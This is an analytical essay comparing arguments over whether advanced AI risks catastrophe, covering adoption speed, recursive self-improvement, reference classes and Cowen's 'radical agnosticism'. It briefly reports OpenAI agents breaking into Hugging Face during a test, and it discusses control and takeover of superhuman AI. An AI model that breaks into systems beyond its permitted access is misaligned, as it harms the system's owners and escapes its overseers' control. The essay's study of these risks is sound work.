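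The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Two weeks before that essay appeared, the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outperforms people. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

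Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count users but don't measure what they use AI for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. The essay estimates that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

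Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on how deeply most people use AI. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not on most people. Laboratories face little regulation and already use their newest models, so the fourteen years in the example might shrink to weeks for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument from slow adoption doesn't apply to misuse. In May 2026, they wrote that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to do harm. Their case on misuse rests on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how well society prepares. Premise 1 also doesn't cover accidents inside laboratories. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so any safeguards that come with adoption would have come too late.

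### Whether AI research escapes the limits

The essay uses self-driving cars as an example of a limit on learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Cars also improve by practising, but developers needed more than two decades because each round of practice had to be safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra divides this limit into two parts. Developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be guinea pigs.

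The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars have taken two decades because present AI needs so much data, and that this could change. This is a fair objection to treating two decades as fixed, but it doesn't remove the whole delay. A company whose car learned to drive in a weekend would still have to convince regulators that it was safe.

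The AI Futures Project sees recursive self-improvement as the crux and expects it to begin between 2027 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think the research community is nowhere near achieving it, and that AI couldn't overcome outside obstacles by improving its own design. They expect automation to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that it expects no sudden jump either, since exponential growth is gradual at every point and can still be very fast.

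Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Evidence about whether it will is therefore important to their view, even though they don't treat the question as a crux.

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the long absence of sustained, open-ended self-improvement in AI "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term catastrophe. Nobody had seen such self-improvement sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. El Louadi adds that people devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

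The right size of that update depends on when the theory predicts self-improvement would begin. Suppose someone gives a 50% credence to the claim that AI can set off such a loop, and thinks that if it can, there was an 80% chance of seeing one by now. Sixty years without a loop are then five times as likely if the claim is false, so her credence falls to about 17%. But Good's theory was about a machine that already surpassed human engineers. No such machine existed between 1965 and 2025, so his theory also predicted no loop in those years, and her credence should hardly move.

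Even an estimate based only on how many years have passed without an event can give it a fair chance of happening soon. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something from how often it has happened so far, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For an event that hasn't happened in 60 years, it gives about a 1.6% chance in the next year and 14% in the next ten. A catastrophe would need more than the loop, but a 14% chance is too high to ignore.

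El Louadi also presents a graph in which the prediction error of AI models falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no break that would suggest self-improvement. He calculated the curve by putting the growth in computing power into a fixed formula for how error falls as computing power rises, so it would be smooth whether or not AI was speeding up its own development. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cites annual spending on research, which rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on an exam-style test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on the test can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the top.

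Developers have reported much more automation since he wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though people supervise that work and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes an open-ended AI safety research project on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. It also reports a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

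None of this is what Good described. METR's figure extends a trend. When OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in September 2026, its agents still needed human help with over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

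Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a model revising its own answers to AI conducting AI research. It is already common under that definition but has never happened under Good's. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described an intermediate situation in May, with shorter design cycles and people still involved. El Louadi's "never" was accurate for the strict definition in November 2025, but it is now a poor guide to how close laboratories are to meeting it.

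### Whether people can keep up with AI

Premise 5 compares AI with people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines to pull far ahead mainly where speed matters, as in chess. They think that in most other areas, trained people with simple tools already do nearly as well as chance events allow. For example, they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests.

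The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level, since forecasting methods have improved repeatedly since the 1980s. Someone who had watched only human runners wouldn't conclude that nothing could go faster than 25 miles per hour. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better tools improve human forecasters too, so this history supports their own view. This reply holds only while people can make good use of the tools. In chess, as their essay says, the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

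*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) provides a partial test of the earlier persuasion forecast. It found that AI outdid debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The essay had already objected to donations as evidence, since people often give to charity willingly and donating needn't go against their interests. The result doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, but it makes it harder to believe that human persuaders are already near the limit of persuasiveness.

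Much of the essay's safety argument depends on this premise. Narayanan and Kapoor propose to control AI with methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and limiting each system's access to what it needs. The AI Futures Project accepts these methods for AI of roughly human ability. It compares a much more capable AI to a hostile intelligence service, against which ordinary computer security isn't enough. Spy agencies also have to ask whether their own staff are loyal, which for AI means asking whether the systems are aligned.

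### Whether institutions adapt in time

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the long history of safety in other industries. Steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new curbs that pause trading.

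The trading curbs came after the crash. Soares's worry about superintelligence was that nobody could learn from extinction afterwards. The record of learning from past failures is therefore good evidence about most harms from AI but weak evidence about extinction.

Slow institutions also support both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, to show how long adoption can take. A government that slow to modernise may be just as slow to protect people. In their May 2026 essay, they blame "sclerosis" in the US federal government for its reluctance to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks. Sluggish institutions therefore strengthen premise 2 but weaken premise 6. The premises can both be true if dangerous uses spread even more slowly than rules do, but Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow ordinary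 adoption doesn't delay misuse.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Measurements of AI's abilities count against predictions that technical progress would stall. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, compared with 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

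Forecasters had expected less. In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and some of them superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) checked the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer. Four concerned AI tests:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
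|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results refute a forecast about test scores, but Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities improve rapidly. They had complained that tests overstate how useful AI is, because the abilities that are easiest to score are seldom the ones that matter most in a job. They also wrote that a technical breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. METR's measurements therefore don't count against the thesis, but a disappointing new model doesn't support it either, though Narayanan and Kapoor noticed people making that argument after the release of GPT-5.

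### Forecasts that were too fast

In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted much slower progress than *AI 2027* did, with a "weakly general" AI arriving in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the pace it had predicted, or about eight months' worth in a year, while most of its descriptive predictions were on schedule. At least one development came sooner than predicted. The US military signed large contracts with AI companies in 2025, which the scenario hadn't expected until late 2026.

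Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, published a similar exercise, *What 2026 looks like*, in 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts this pattern. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were also overoptimistic about technologies that depend on building things. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

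*AI 2027* is easier to prove wrong than forecasts of slow adoption because it gave numbers and dates. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* forecast that adoption would be "far slower" than others predicted, but gave no figure at which the forecast would be wrong. When the *AI 2027* forecasters ask what 2035 or 2045 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer, because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They are entitled to say they don't know, but a prediction of slow adoption that doesn't say how slow shouldn't get credit for not having been proved wrong. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* is specific enough to be proved wrong. It predicted in early 2026 that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory, counting AI, would grow from thousands to hundreds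 of thousands.

### Adoption in 2026

Recent figures mostly support the claim that using AI more doesn't quickly produce more of what people want. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), published in September, reported a finding by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

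The US Census Bureau surveys a much wider range of firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using it in under five years. Electricity took decades, though a firm counts as an AI user even if it has barely changed how it works. In a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor cited the continuing demand for radiologists as a sign that AI more often assists workers than replaces them.

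The AI Futures Project prefers to measure adoption by how much people pay. By that measure it is fast, since OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from over $20 billion in 2025 to a reported $40 billion or more by August 2026. Even so, the gains may come slowly, because firms can pay for a tool for years before they learn to use it well.

### The long run

All these figures cover a few years in which people still did most of the work of developing AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that extending current trends did as well as its human forecasters or better, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. Applying the same method to AI would predict that abilities keep growing fast and adoption keeps growing steadily. But the essay and *AI 2027* disagree most about what happens if AI takes over its own development, which would break those trends.

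Accurate short-run forecasts don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had been resolved had almost no correlation with how dangerous they expected the rest of the century to be. *AI is not normal technology* calls it a non sequitur to infer that AI is like past technologies because its early effects are gradual. Change that starts slowly can still speed up later.

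Asked what follows the world they describe, Narayanan and Kapoor answer "We do not know". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* imagines minds like ours entering the economy, and suggests that even a slow future might be stranger than the word "normal" implies. Narayanan and Kapoor have never given a figure, but the AI Futures Project guesses that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. It argues that a danger decades away would still deserve some preparation now.

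A skeptic who argues for a low probability of catastrophe has to decide how sure he is that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to transform the economy. If AI belongs in the same class, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that it will take decades too, based on three cases out of three. But whether AI belongs in that class is disputed, so 80% is generous to the slow view unless the skeptic has other evidence for it.

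Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 1% chance if AI is a normal technology and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they are 80% confident that AI is normal, their overall probability of catastrophe is 4.8%, and they would have to be about 95% confident to get it below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would not supply the 1% or 20% figure, because they think such probabilities have no sound basis.

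## Whether good outcomes are as unprecedented as catastrophes

Someone who is 80% confident that AI will behave like earlier technologies treats an ordinary future as the default until evidence changes their mind. Many people do the same without putting a number on it. A machine taking over the world sounds to them like a film, so they think it less likely. They are applying a weirdness discount, lowering their credence in a claim because it describes something strange or unprecedented.

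The commentator Richard Hanania argues in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* that people rightly ignore most science fiction as a guide to the future, even when they can't say where a particular story goes wrong. He thinks stories about alien minds deserve the same treatment, whether the minds come from other planets or laboratories, and that whoever "has an elaborate story to tell" carries the burden of proof. One of his readers replied that the future will be "science-fictional either way".

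### When strangeness is a reason for doubt

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* treats the reaction "that's too wild" as a low prior. A founder who says her startup will be the next Google may have arguments nobody can fault, but almost no startups become Google, so she needs evidence that hers is different. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked.

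The founder's case can be judged against a class of similar companies. Without such a class, a person who calls a claim weird is only describing what they are used to. *Against the weirdness heuristic* illustrates this with wireless earphones, which its author imagined in about 2009 and Apple released in 2016. The example is weak because people remember the imagined gadgets that were later made and forget the others.

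The atomic bomb is a better example. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, said the bomb would "never go off". Leahy had good reason to doubt it, since nothing he knew about explosives suggested that bringing together two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein had overcome the same doubt in President Roosevelt by telling him which materials could sustain a chain reaction and why. Nielsen admits that people worried about superintelligence find it hard to be so specific, because any route to disaster they can describe in detail is one that people were clever enough to think of.

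Credences in all possible futures add up to 100%, so someone who discounts only catastrophe raises their credence in good outcomes without any evidence for them. A fair discount would apply to every possible future, including the one they treat as the default.

### Karnofsky's argument that every long-run view is strange

Karnofsky's suspicion of strange claims kept him skeptical about AI for years. He changed his mind partly because he couldn't find a view of humanity's long-run future that wasn't strange. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, he compares three such views.

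He thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which people or their digital descendants might settle the whole galaxy. That would put everyone alive today at the very beginning of a civilization lasting billions of years. He finds this suspicious, as anyone should when told they live at the most important moment in history.

A more conservative person agrees that settlement will happen but thinks it will take 500 years, or even 100,000 because many civilizations will rise and fall first. Karnofsky draws both views on a timeline from the galaxy's formation to the end of settlement, more than a billion years from now. The gap between them is narrower than a pixel, so on either view people alive today are among the first of an enormous number.

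The skeptic says that nobody will ever settle the galaxy, perhaps because it is technically impossible, nobody will want to, or humanity will die out first. Karnofsky gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%. But near-certainty would require great confidence about the limits of technology or about what people will choose over the next 100,000 years. Extinction caused by AI wouldn't rule out settlement either, because the machines might spread through the galaxy themselves.

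He makes a similar argument about money. Most people expect the economy to go on growing by a few percent a year. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out what would happen if growth of 2% a year lasted another 8,200 years:

1.02<sup>8200</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>

The Milky Way contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling much faster than light, so the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's for every atom. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up until it hits a limit, or end in a collapse.

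Some readers objected that growth doesn't have to use more matter, because people can come to value the same atoms more highly. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, replies with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose one blissful second could be worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose too that every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. Growth of 2% would overtake even that in about 9,000 years. (He puts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the mistake changes the date by only about 116 years.)

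### Growth may fade, and this century may be ordinary

The calculation rules out 2% growth forever, but few skeptics' arguments depend on that. Growth could fade instead. Suppose the rate is 2% now and each year's rate is 99% of the previous year's, so 1.98% next year. The economy would level off at a little over seven times its present size, and nobody living through the change would find it remarkable. Karnofsky accepts that growth might decline gradually and never recover.

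Karnofsky thinks an acceleration is more likely, because growth has sped up over most of history. A chart of the world economy since 1950 shows steady growth, but one that starts in 5000 BC bends sharply upwards. One curve fitted to the longer record reaches infinity between 2043 and 2065. He warns against relying on it too heavily. Output can't be infinite, so the curve has to fail at some point, and two centuries of steady growth may be a sign that it already has.

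The more serious objection is that we can infer little about this century from the very long run. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky imagines a reader saying "Call me in a few thousand years". He answers that people in the distant future matter too, and that a long view makes it easier to notice strange possibilities. Neither answer is a reason to think anything is more likely to happen before 2100.

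Karnofsky deals with the objection better when he works out a prior. If people will launch a galactic civilization at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, and each century is equally likely, the chance that it happens in this one is 1 in 1,000. In 2021 he put the chance that this is the most important century, in some such sense, at 15 to 30%. To get from 1 in 1,000 to that range, evidence specific to this century has to multiply the odds by about 175 to 430. He puts the gap at roughly a hundredfold and accepts that he has to supply that evidence.

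The claim that human-level AI will arrive this century needs much less evidence. Karnofsky cites a report that imagined someone who knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had made, and that they hadn't succeeded by 2021. The report estimated that this person should assign a probability of 8% to its arrival by 2036 and 20% by 2100. People had been trying only since 1956, so the coming decades would contain a large share of all the effort ever made.

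Karnofsky's argument therefore does little to weaken the position of a skeptic who expects only gradual change in the next few decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, provided that AI doesn't become far more capable than people.

### What a good future would require

If AI becomes far more capable than people, a good future requires either that people keep lasting control of systems that can outthink them, or that those systems keep treating people well long after they no longer have to.

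People control some things more powerful than themselves. In many countries, elected politicians have for generations commanded armies that could overthrow them, though in others the army took over. But soldiers are no cleverer than politicians, so this is a precedent for controlling superior force, not superior intelligence.

Companies and governments come closer to a precedent, because thousands of people working together can do things that no individual could. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates that companies hold more than half of the world's assets, yet owners, courts and voters still restrain them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which matches people at most mental work.) Freitas-Groff doubts how far the comparison goes, because an organisation consists of the people it is supposed to outdo, and it stops if they refuse to work.

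The obvious precedent for lasting benevolence is parents, who look after children far less capable than they are. But evolution gave parents strong reasons to care, and the gap in ability closes as children grow up. People's treatment of other species is less reassuring. Freitas-Groff gives an average decline of 69% in wildlife populations since 1970. People also protect gorillas and whales, though usually after nearly wiping them out.

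Hanania gives a 10% chance that AI will simply be benevolent, perhaps because reason and morality go together, and he says that humans are more moral than other animals. But humans have also driven more species to extinction than any other animal has. Freitas-Groff grants that optimists have a better reply, since people may be able to design AI to care about humans, whereas nobody designed humans to care about gorillas. Designing AI this way would make a good future more likely, but it has no precedent either.

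Hanania lists eight reasons why the pessimists might be wrong, with probabilities he says he made up, and calculates an 88% chance that at least one is right. In three of them, AI never gets far ahead of people, because research stalls (35%), extra intelligence brings little advantage (25%), or the idea of general intelligence is a mistake (35%). The other five describe how things could go well even if AI did get far ahead, for example because it is benevolent or finds it useful to bargain with people.

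Hanania treats the reasons as independent, which gives a 68% chance that at least one of the three holds. If none does, the other five leave a 38% chance of catastrophe. Multiplying that by the 32% chance that all three fail gives his 12%. Most of his reassurance therefore comes from doubting that AI will get far ahead. He admits that some of the eight reasons overlap, which would raise both the 38% and the 12%.

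### Inventions against species

Past cases might show which futures are unusual, but people disagree about which cases to count. Scott Alexander described this dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee what AI will do. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a species in the human line has about a dozen times given rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which suggests a risk near 100%. He thinks neither side can win by picking the set of cases that supports its view, a practice known as reference class tennis.

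Alexander gives no evidence for his dozen cases, and a species that gradually evolves into another hasn't been killed by it. Freitas-Groff leaves out such changes and finds that new species very rarely drive others to extinction. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but they have never held the fate of mice in their hands. He calculated the chance of human extinction within 50 years that each of several classes would suggest:

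| Reference class | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived, more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that people could have feared would end humanity | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Other known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages for inventions and species are much closer together than Alexander's 0% and 100%. Both depend heavily on what Freitas-Groff counted.

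No invention has caused human extinction, so he used a relative of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated risk from the next one is 1 ÷ (2*n* + 2). Counting about 80 past inventions as threatening gives 0.6%, and counting about seven gives 6.3%. Seven harmless cases are very little evidence. If each had carried a 48% risk of ending humanity, humans would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all seven. But he thinks his averages for inventions are probably too high, because the method ignores the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

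About half of the large animal species died out soon after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the estimated extinction risk is 50%. But humans are the only one of the eight living great ape species to have caused widespread extinctions, so the average over all eight is about 6%. Averaged over some 450 primate species, it is 0.1%. The extinctions also took place over tens of thousands of years. Freitas-Groff can convert them into a 50-year risk only by assuming that AI might do as much thinking in decades as people did in all that time.

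A good reason to prefer one reference class would be that its members share with AI the features that produce the outcome. Inventions have been survivable partly because most do nothing until somebody uses them, and people can stop using them. Humans displaced other animals because they could plan, cooperate and take over land that the animals needed. AI is an invention, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face planned and cooperated, which steam engines cannot do. People also trained those agents and then contained them, which mammoths could not do to humans. Both classes therefore deserve some weight, and the right weights may change as AI changes.

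Suppose someone gives 70% weight to inventions and 30% to species. Using Freitas-Groff's averages, they would estimate a 4.7% risk of extinction. Counting humans as the only relevant species raises the estimate to about 18%, and averaging over all primates lowers it to 2.8%. In this example, the choice of cases within the species class matters more than the choice between species and inventions. Freitas-Groff expects the risk to be higher if it also includes people permanently losing control.

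### What is left of the discount

To see how much difference it makes to apply the discount evenly, suppose someone starts with a 40% credence that AI never gets far ahead of people, 40% that it does and things go well, and 20% that it does and causes a catastrophe. They then divide their credence in each outcome they find strange by ten and rescale all three to add up to 100%.

| Futures he discounts | AI never gets far ahead | AI gets far ahead, good outcome | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if AI gets far ahead |
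|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| Catastrophe only | 49% | 49% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Both futures in which AI gets far ahead | 87% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 33% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% | 33% |

Discounting only the catastrophe is unfair. It cuts the risk to 2.4% and makes a world with superhuman AI look safe. Discounting all three futures changes nothing, which is right for claims about the very long run if Karnofsky is correct that every view of it is strange. For this century, the third row is the fairest to the skeptic, because a few more decades without superhuman AI wouldn't be strange. The risk there falls to 4.3%, but only because the skeptic is now 87% sure that AI won't get far ahead. If it does, he should still put the chance of catastrophe at one in three.

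A tenfold discount is also hard to justify. It leaves him with a 13% credence that AI will ever get far ahead, while the report Karnofsky cites estimated a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100 without using any evidence about how well AI works. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because getting far ahead is a step beyond reaching human level. But he would need a reason to think that step is unlikely as well as strange.

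He might reply that strange events can be much rarer than one in ten. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, from From the New World, criticises people who doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe but still give the general idea at least 1%. Past small disasters don't guarantee even a 1% chance of a vastly larger one that has never happened. Freitas-Groff's extrapolation from recorded AI accidents to one that kills eight billion people fits this view, since it gave only about 0.07% over 50 years, though he warns that none of the curves he used fits the data. By the same reasoning, a lasting good future alongside superhuman AI has no guaranteed minimum probability either, because it is just as far beyond anything on record.

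The skeptic can still argue that a catastrophe is stranger than a good outcome, because more of ordinary life continues in a good future. If he divides the probability of a good outcome by five and that of a catastrophe by ten, the overall risk hardly changes, at 4%, but the risk if AI gets far ahead drops from 33% to 20%. To justify the larger discount for catastrophe, he would have to show that people are more likely to keep control of something cleverer than themselves, or to be treated well by it, than to lose out to it.

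## Inferring safety from unpredictability

A skeptic of AI catastrophe who can't show that people will keep control of smarter machines may argue that nobody can show anything either way, because nobody can foresee what such machines will do. The economist Tyler Cowen published the best-known version of this argument on his blog in March 2023.

### Cowen's case for agnosticism

Cowen (2023) argues that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", without any truly radical technological change, and that AI will end this. He compares AI to the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific revolution but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its effects. Even so, he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have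 the press.

He therefore declines to argue on their own terms with people who predict a high risk of extinction. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, and calls extinction a distant possibility, like every other future.

Cowen also explains why intelligent people talk themselves into pessimism. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. One word ("boom!") is enough, while a story in which society adapts has to explain how many things fit together. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer she goes on, under an "illusion of predictability". This bias is plausible, and a pessimist should correct for it. But the correction can only return her to the credence she would have had without the story of destruction, and Cowen doesn't say what that should be.

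He imagines readers asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the calm period is ending anyway and China would keep building AI if America stopped. He wants America to "take the plunge", though he also supports alignment research and has funded some.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten by describing what he called the safe-uncertainty fallacy, which is inferring that things will be fine because nobody can predict them. He wrote that people had made the same mistake about when AI would arrive by treating an unknown date as a distant one. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, so he thought Cowen was probably right that people will survive, but he still considered the argument a bad one. He couldn't tell what its strongest version was,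 so he considered three versions.

Cowen may mean that things very rarely threaten to kill everybody, so our estimate of the risk should stay low until somebody makes a strong case for raising it. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody knows how often such ships kill the inhabitants of the planets they reach, but that would be no reason to relax. AI has no agreed base rate either, as the dispute over whether to compare it with inventions or with species showed.

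Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, or they might be long dead or interested only in Venus. But these futures aren't equally likely or equally specific, so counting them doesn't show how likely extinction is. Someone could push the figure below 0.5% by listing more harmless futures, or raise it by listing more ways to die, such as alien germs, a weapon or a careless landing.

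Alexander's last guess is that Cowen gives a claim no credence until somebody proves it. He recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence the new virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question and there was also no evidence that it couldn't. Lack of evidence is sometimes a good reason for doubt. An untested drug probably doesn't cure cancer, for example, but that conclusion rests on the base rate, since most things don't cure cancer.

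Alexander's definition is a little unfair to Cowen, who never writes that AI is certain to be fine. But Cowen does write that he thinks the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. That is a forecast of the long-run effects of a radical technology, and he says in his essay that nobody can make such forecasts. If every specific scenario is unlikely, then every specific good outcome is unlikely too, and a hundred unlikely routes to catastrophe can add up to a large risk.

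### Predicting the outcome without the details

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that his worry didn't depend on a specific scenario. He expects anything much smarter and faster than people to end up in control by default if it can be copied and somebody has given it a goal. He thinks nobody could have foreseen cities when people first used fire, but someone could have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals. In the Greek myth of Prometheus, as he learned it, the gods forbade people fire because it would let them displace the gods.

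The myth is poor evidence of foresight, since the Greeks told it long after people had mastered fire. But Mowshowitz is right that a broad prediction can be reliable when detailed ones are hopeless. Skeptics can use the same defence, because "society will muddle through" is also a broad prediction.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated Cowen at a conference, accepted more of Cowen's premise. He agreed that the uncertainty was tremendous and put little weight on any one scenario, but still gave existential catastrophe about a 5% chance within 20 years. He recalled that a year earlier Cowen had said that forecasts of AI's arrival made his head hurt, and that AI had then advanced quickly. The people who had predicted this progress, many of whom ran or worked in AI laboratories, were now worried about controlling AI. Their record is good evidence about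 the pace of progress but, as the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested, much weaker evidence about extinction.

### What deep uncertainty does support

Cowen's essay contains a better argument, which he came closer to making on a podcast that May. According to the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". On this reading, deep uncertainty weakens the case for drastic action without showing that the risk is small. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on a Stanford University blog, quotes him as having "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, which is consistent with giving it a 10% chance.

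Uncertainty weakens the case for drastic action because people can't foresee the effects of the action either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a government is considering a ban that would cut it to 5% if it worked. If the ban went wrong, perhaps by giving a more reckless country the lead, the risk would rise to 15%. If success and failure are equally likely, the expected risk stays at 10%. If success has a 70% chance, the expected risk falls to 8%, a reduction of two percentage points instead of five.

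Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but think governments need a stronger justification for restricting people before any harm has occurred, especially if less restrictive measures would help. Someone who shares Alexander's 33% estimate could agree with all of this.

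The argument doesn't support going ahead with AI, because nobody can foresee the effects of that policy either. Mowshowitz said he wouldn't board a plane with even a 90% chance of landing safely, and that if everyone had to board one eventually, he would start work on airplane safety. He also considered the argument that America should build AI before China does, using numbers he didn't endorse. If people die with 50% probability when America builds AI first and 75% when China does, America might be right to go ahead. But the risk would still be 50%, and he objected to treating it as "undefined and therefore almost zero".

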